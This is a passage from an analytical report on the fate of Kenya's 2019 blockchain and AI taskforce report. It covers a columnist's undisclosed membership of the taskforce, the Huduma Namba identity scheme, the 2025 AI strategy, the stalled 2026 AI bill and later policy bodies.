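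He was writing about the parliamentary vetting of John Mbadi, the nominee for Treasury minister. When asked his opinion of blockchain and cryptocurrency, Mbadi pleaded ignorance and said he would consult ICT. The Speaker, who chaired the session, also pleaded ignorance and moved on. Walubengo thought the subject would stay neglected until there was another scandal like Worldcoin, a project that had paid Kenyans more than $50 each in cryptocurrency for iris scans. The Worldcoin scandal had led Parliament to set up an inquiry.

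He also accused the state of contradicting itself, because the revenue authority had provided for a tax on cryptocurrency gains since 2022 while a 2015 Central Bank circular warned banks not to handle the trades. The two positions are compatible, since a state can tax an activity that it wants banks to avoid, but they don't amount to a policy. He reasonably asked the incoming ministers for the Treasury and ICT to state one.

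"Everything went quiet" is an exaggeration. The Central Bank had at least considered a digital currency and, as CoinDesk reported, published the benefits and risks that respondents raised. The 2024 column also doesn't mention AI, so it is not evidence that the government ignored that half of the report.

In his columns of 2018, 2019, 2020 and August 2024, Walubengo wrote about the taskforce in the third person and didn't mention that he had been a member. In 2024 he wrote that "they" had published the report. He did not hide his membership elsewhere. The Kabarak programme listed it, and he signed the accountants' slides "Member National Taskforce on Blockchain & AI". The omission matters most in 2019, when the *Nation* published his favourable account of the report and identified him only as a lecturer. In the later columns he criticised the government for neglecting advice that he had helped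 to give. The columns are therefore not an outsider's account, though his observations may still be accurate.

### Codes of conduct for AI

Walubengo discussed AI regulation at more length in another KICTANet column, which he wrote a week after the organisation held a round table on AI. The column is undated but, judging by KICTANet's post numbers, it came before the August 2024 one. Walubengo thought strict rules could slow innovation and no rules would encourage irresponsible AI. He preferred a middle course in which industry and civil society write a code of conduct, which regulators would endorse and oversee. He called this self-regulation and noted that the media, advertising and credit card industries already used it.

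He doubted that such codes would deal with every problem. To explain why, he used Jovan Kurbalija's "AI Pyramid", which divides AI into four layers. Kurbalija is the director of the think tank DiploFoundation.

| Layer | Problems Walubengo raised |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Kenyan developers pay relatively high prices for foreign computing power |
| Data | Bias, copyright, a fair share for data owners, conditions for workers who label data |
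| Models | Liability for harm, false identification, manipulation of voters |
| Applications | Users entering sensitive information, credit for AI-assisted work |

A code could require a company to check its data for bias, but it could not make computing power cheaper. It also could not easily settle Walubengo's example of a fatal self-driving car accident, where the fault might lie with the manufacturer, the software developer, a 5G network that delayed the stop signal, or a passenger who failed to take control. Even if each company had followed its own industry's code, a court would still have to decide who should pay. Walubengo wrote that there were no clear answers yet.

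His approach partly overlaps with the report's. The sandbox would be temporary, while a code would apply to its signatories all the time, but both give industry much of the initiative. He paid more attention to liability than the published accounts of the report do. In *Old Cracks New Tech*, Nyabola had recommended a more legal approach, with a review of AI systems already in use, research into legislation, and a framework for applying the Data Protection Act to AI and blockchain. Unlike a code, legislation can bind firms that refuse to sign up.

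Walubengo had heard an objection to self-regulation at a Nairobi forum on 1 August 2019, a week after the handover. Senator Halake, who sat on the same panel, called it "a broken system in the country", according to Mwongera and Kidiavai (2019), in *Report of the 12th Kenya Internet Governance Forum*. She said that 80 per cent of medication was counterfeit even though there were regulators. Her example is about weak regulators, but they are also a problem for Walubengo's proposal, which relies on regulators to oversee the codes. Walubengo was there for the separate data protection taskforce, and argued that Kenya was losing business to Ghana, South Africa and Mauritius because they had privacy laws.

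His thinking about AI data had also changed since 2018. In the column on regulation, he asked how companies acquire data, whether it is representative and who should profit from it, and he did not propose putting it on a blockchain. By asking whether data is representative, he raised a fault in the X-ray example that no ledger could fix.

### Statements as Deputy Data Commissioner

When Walubengo announced the data protection office's sandbox in July 2025, he said that data protection was not meant to stifle innovation, according to ODPC (2025). Firms in this sandbox would still have to comply with data protection standards, so it is stricter than the taskforce's version as Nyabola understood it. On 10 March 2026 he joined an online discussion hosted by Nation Media Group, where participants brought up data breaches and apps that request more information than users understand, according to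 ODPC (2026). Neither account mentions the taskforce, but both are short summaries, so he may have referred to it in passing.

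## What became of the report?

At the handover in July 2019, Mucheru promised that Kenyans would be able to comment on the report before it went to Parliament. According to Korir, he also said the government would fully support the recommendations. This was odd, because it committed the government before the public or Parliament had had a say.

The ministry published the report, but it is less clear whether it collected responses or whether Parliament debated the proposals. Nation's *Inside Kenya's blockchain ecosystem* (2020) suggests that politicians had not yet taken them up. It quotes Mucheru as saying that "the great challenge is now passing the information to the political class", and the reporter concludes that the government still needs political backing to use the technology in Huduma Namba and in IFMIS, the state's system for managing public money. The article appeared on 9 February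 2020, but the reporter evidently wrote some of it earlier, since it refers to an academy that opened on "July 15 this year". Mucheru's remark may therefore date from soon after the handover.

At the parliamentary vetting of August 2024, both the Treasury nominee and the Speaker pleaded ignorance of blockchain. This also suggests that Parliament had not discussed the report in any depth, though the evidence is weak because the 2022 election had changed Parliament's membership.

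### The industry's review

In August 2019 Roselyn Gicira, who chaired the Blockchain Association of Kenya, led a meeting of blockchain experts in Nairobi to critique the report. They discussed governance, land and housing, finance, healthcare, food security, manufacturing and culture. For each, they considered the existing problems, the results they expected within one to five years, and how long full adoption would take, according to Nation's *Go for blockchain and AI, forum urges Kenyan firms*.

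The participants seem to have offered little criticism. They concluded that the technologies offered more opportunities than challenges, and most added uses of their own. Cyril Michino wanted manufacturers and supermarkets to track stock on a shared ledger from processing to the shelf. Pablo Muigai, a developer, described a meat exporter who lost a million shillings because someone at the airport had filled in the documents with poor handwriting and spelling errors. Johnson Gitonga, a writer, knew a man who lost six containers of avocados because the importer declared them rejects and there was no trusted second opinion.

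The last two examples are weak arguments for a blockchain. A typed form would have solved the exporter's problem, and the avocado seller needed an independent inspector at the port.

Amos Kinuthia, from the blockchain training firm DLBRT, proposed putting all Huduma Namba data on a government blockchain. CoinGeek had attributed that idea to a taskforce member, but Kinuthia is not on any of the lists of members, so CoinGeek may have mistaken a speaker at this meeting for a member. If so, the taskforce's own identity proposal was less radical than CoinGeek implied.

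The meeting also called for schools to teach the new technologies. Ndemo had a similar complaint about universities. He told the Nation that Kenya seemed to be "taking too long" to realise how important these skills were, though he was satisfied with the ministry's support.

### Huduma Namba

Nyabola found in 2021 that the government had begun to carry out only one of the report's recommendations, the single identity database. Even that overstates the report's influence, because, as she notes in *Old Cracks New Tech*, the government announced the Huduma Namba registration drive in February 2019, five months before Mucheru received the report.

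The taskforce most likely endorsed a digital identity project that the state was going to pursue anyway. When Mucheru launched the taskforce, the press published a list of its subjects that already included a single digital identity, so the government had the idea before the members started work. Nyabola also describes Huduma Namba as the culmination of decades of attempts to reform Kenya's identity system. The taskforce could have influenced the scheme informally, since Onyango had described the report as finished in November 2018 and the ministry could have learned of its contents before the formal handover.

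Officials soon threatened to deny services to people who did not register for the new number, and members of minority groups sued. They argued that this coercion was unconstitutional and that the new system did nothing about the discrimination in the old one. Some minorities had long struggled to get identity cards, and someone without a card may be unable to prove who she is when she tries to register. A "single source of truth" can make this exclusion worse. Under the old system a sympathetic clinic or school might have accepted another document, but if every office checks the same database, they will all turn her away.

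According to Nyabola, the case forced the government to suspend the scheme and "hastily pass" a data protection law. Only the last stage can have been hasty, because the separate taskforce on which Walubengo sat had been working on data protection since 2018. The lawsuit probably did more to get the law passed than the report on distributed ledgers and AI, which treated the identity number mainly as a way to speed up the use of new technology.

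In January 2020 the High Court let the scheme continue, on condition that the government first put in place a proper legal framework. It also barred the government from collecting DNA and the GPS coordinates of people's homes. In October 2021 the court quashed the rollout of Huduma cards because the state had not first assessed the risks to people's data. President William Ruto's government, which took office in 2022, dropped the Huduma name. In 2023 it replaced the scheme that the taskforce had recommended with Maisha Namba, which also aims to give each person one number.

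### What the 2025 AI strategy owes to the report

The ICT ministry's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) is the official document with the clearest link to the taskforce. Kenya launched the strategy on 27 March 2025, according to EY's *Kenya releases the National AI Strategy 2025-2030* (2025). It lists the 2019 report first among "previous policy efforts" on AI and summarises one of the taskforce's conclusions, that regulators must balance innovation and competition against the protection of consumers, market integrity, financial stability and human life.

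The passage acknowledges the taskforce but shows little influence from it. It does not attribute any of the strategy's measures to the taskforce, and almost any panel on AI could have recommended the balance it describes. The strategy names a more direct source, the National Digital Master Plan for 2022 to 2032, which called for a national AI strategy and listed what it should address, including safety, access to datasets and the role of county governments.

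The ministry also started a new consultation instead of building on the taskforce's hearings. Researchers reviewed foreign and African strategies, interviewed officials and donors, ran focus groups and an online survey, and held town hall meetings with technology communities in the counties. People who attended the first workshops voted for a smaller working group, which helped choose the priorities. The German, British and Canadian governments and the European Union supported the work. The process was more open, at least in design, than the 2018 taskforce, which Mucheru had chosen.

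The taskforce concentrated on corruption, while the strategy argues for AI as a source of economic growth, better public services, international competitiveness and jobs. It mentions transparency as one benefit of more efficient government. It treats blockchain as one of several technologies that AI can improve, along with 3D printing and virtual reality.

The taskforce was right to warn about foreign training data, which was still a problem in 2025. The strategy reports that Kenya scored 44.44 per cent for data availability in a 2023 index by the consultancy Oxford Insights. Officials and others the researchers interviewed blamed outdated record keeping and manual processes in government. The strategy responds by making data one of its three pillars, alongside infrastructure and research. Its concern about AI systems built abroad resembles the taskforce's, but this was a common worry in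 African policy by 2025, so the ministry may not have taken it from the report.

Some of the taskforce's other proposals, such as a larger fibre-optic network, were already government policy. According to the strategy, the government built about 8,900 km of fibre over ten years, much of that time before the taskforce's report. It is working with companies to reach 100,000 km by 2027.

### The draft policy and the stalled bill

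The strategy promised a national AI policy, and the government began writing one in November 2025, according to CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University. While that work was under way, Senator Karen Nyamu introduced an AI bill. It was published on 19 February 2026 and had its first reading on 2 April, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). The Senate then sent it to its ICT committee and invited written comments until 5 May, Ngugi (2026) reported for Techweez.

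The bill would fill a gap in the taskforce's proposals, which did not include a duty to test AI systems or explain their decisions. It sorts systems by how severely they threaten health, safety, rights, the environment and society, and would ban the most dangerous category. Before deploying AI, organisations would have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights. They would also have to make sure that people can trace and explain how a system reached its result. An AI Commissioner could audit systems, demand records and impose fines.

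A credit-scoring program could reject a market trader because her payments are small and irregular. Under the bill, the lender might have to check before launch whether the program treats such traders unfairly, and keep enough information to explain a refusal. But these duties depend partly on whether credit scoring counts as high-risk, and CIPIT complains that the bill sets no clear criteria for that. Two lenders with the same program could reasonably classify it differently, at least until the Commissioner issued guidance.

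The bill also includes regulatory sandboxes, on stricter terms than the taskforce proposed. Breaching a sandbox's safeguards would be a serious offence, punishable by a fine of up to five million shillings, two years in prison or both. CIPIT thinks the sandbox provisions lack the detail needed to show what the trials are for.

The ICT committee rejected the bill in October. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that the committee thought the fines, criminal liability and compliance duties would drive local developers out of a young market. Ngugi finds the concern reasonable, since Kenyan AI firms are mostly start-ups that adapt open-source tools and have little money for lawyers, but points out that the rejection leaves Kenya without a dedicated AI law. The Data Protection Act covers some automated decisions.

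On 4 December 2026 the committee's reason was that legislation should wait for the policy, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*. CIPIT had made the same point. The two reasons are compatible, because a finished policy could help senators decide which duties are worth their cost. The committee's recommendation is not a vote of the whole Senate, and Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, a page on a Kenyan site that tracks Parliament, lists the bill at the second reading stage.

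The policy is further along but not finished. In late July 2026 the government opened public consultation on a draft covering AI and other emerging technologies, and the ICT minister, William Kabogo, said that public input would influence how Kenya governs AI, according to Capital FM. *Kenya AI Policy Draft Released for Public Consultation* (Ngugi, 2026) gave the deadline as 4 August, only a week after the article was published, which left little time to read and respond to a national policy.

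It is hard to credit the taskforce with either document. According to The Standard's *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*, the bill refers to the European Union's AI Act and the 2025 strategy. CIPIT's history of Kenyan AI governance covers the strategy, an earlier bill on a robotics and AI society, and a 2025 parliamentary motion, but does not mention the taskforce. The report may have had some indirect influence through the strategy. The committee's reluctance to burden start-ups also resembles the taskforce's permissive approach, although senators could have worried about compliance costs without the 2019 report.

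### Who advises the government on AI?

The taskforce's proposed "brains trust" has several partial successors. On 30 June 2026 the Cabinet set up a standing committee on AI. It will coordinate policy across government and promote innovation, jobs and better public services, according to Capital FM's *Govt Unveils AI Committee to Steer National Strategy* (2026). *Kenya's Cabinet forms AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy* (Whitehead, 2026) adds that the committee is meant to drive the national AI strategy. Unlike a panel of experts, a Cabinet committee has the authority to settle disputes between ministries, but ministers are unlikely to follow AI research closely.

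The advisory committee in Nyamu's bill is closer to what the taskforce described. Its experts would advise the Commissioner on emerging trends, ethical guidelines and help for workers whose jobs change. The committee will exist only if the bill or something similar becomes law. The planned AI Safety Institute would do more technical work.

By August 2026 Kenya had a strategy, a proposed law and a draft policy, and Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* (2026) asked who would be in charge. CIPIT doubts that Kenya needs a separate AI Commissioner and asks whether an existing body, such as the data protection office, could do the work. That office already handles complaints about personal data, so a rejected borrower could complain to one office instead of two. But many AI risks, such as a faulty program in a factory, have little to do with personal data, and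 the office would need new staff to handle them.

### The other proposals

The table compares the main proposals with what followed. "Other reasons" means that the government or a regulator had a motive or plan that did not depend on the report.

| Proposal | What Kenya has done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Single identity database | Announced Huduma Namba before the handover; later replaced it with Maisha Namba | Done for other reasons |
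| AI regulation | Strategy in 2025; draft policy and stalled bill in 2026 | Unfinished; the strategy cites the report |
| Sandboxes | One for capital markets in 2019 and one for data protection in 2025 | Partly done, apparently for other reasons |
| Digital fiat currency | Central Bank consulted the public in 2022 and lost interest in 2023 | Not done |
| Rules for digital assets | Virtual Asset Service Providers Act in 2025 | Done for other reasons |
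| Land records | Online registry from 2021, starting in Nairobi | Computerisation begun; cause unclear |
| Blockchain vote tallying | Online publication of polling station results in 2022 | Not done at the 2022 election |

None of these was clearly carried out because of the report. The strategy comes closest, because it at least names the taskforce.

In the Nation's 2020 article, the author Benjamin Arunda said that the Capital Markets Authority was gradually increasing the use of blockchain by creating a sandbox. The authority had issued its sandbox rules in March 2019, before the taskforce handed over its report, so the handover did not prompt them. The taskforce and the authority were both at work in 2018 and may have influenced each other, or they may have borrowed the same idea from regulators abroad. A sandbox for AI in general was still only a recommendation when the Nairobi round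 table met in April 2026.

Regulation of digital assets took longer, and Ruto signed the Virtual Asset Service Providers Act in October 2025, more than six years after the handover. The Act requires businesses that deal in cryptocurrencies and similar assets to obtain a licence, and divides their supervision between the Central Bank and the Capital Markets Authority. By then the government had a stronger reason to act, because in February 2024 the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, had put Kenya on its "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring, and it expected Kenya to license and supervise such businesses. The law gave the industry some of the legal certainty that the taskforce wanted, but its main purpose was to control a risk rather than to help small firms raise money.

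Mucheru had praised the proposed digital land register because it would make borrowing easier. A landowner who had pledged her title to one bank and found a better interest rate at another would not have to repeat the whole process, since the first bank could pass the information on. An ordinary online registry can make this possible if both banks trust it. In April 2021 the government launched one in Nairobi, called Ardhisasa, in line with the taskforce's first step of computerising the existing records. But a corrupt official can still change an online entry unnoticed unless someone outside the registry also keeps a copy.

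Something like that did happen with votes in the 2022 presidential election, when the electoral commission posted images of the results forms from more than 46,000 polling stations on a public website. Parties and newspapers could download them and add up the totals themselves. If an official had later replaced a form, anyone who had saved the original could have exposed the change. This gave Kenyans much of the protection that Walubengo wanted from a shared ledger, without a blockchain.

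The 2022 election also partly tested Ndemo's argument that parties would have less to dispute if they received the results as they came in. Parties could follow the results forms as the commission posted them, but the losing side still challenged the outcome in the Supreme Court, which upheld it that September.
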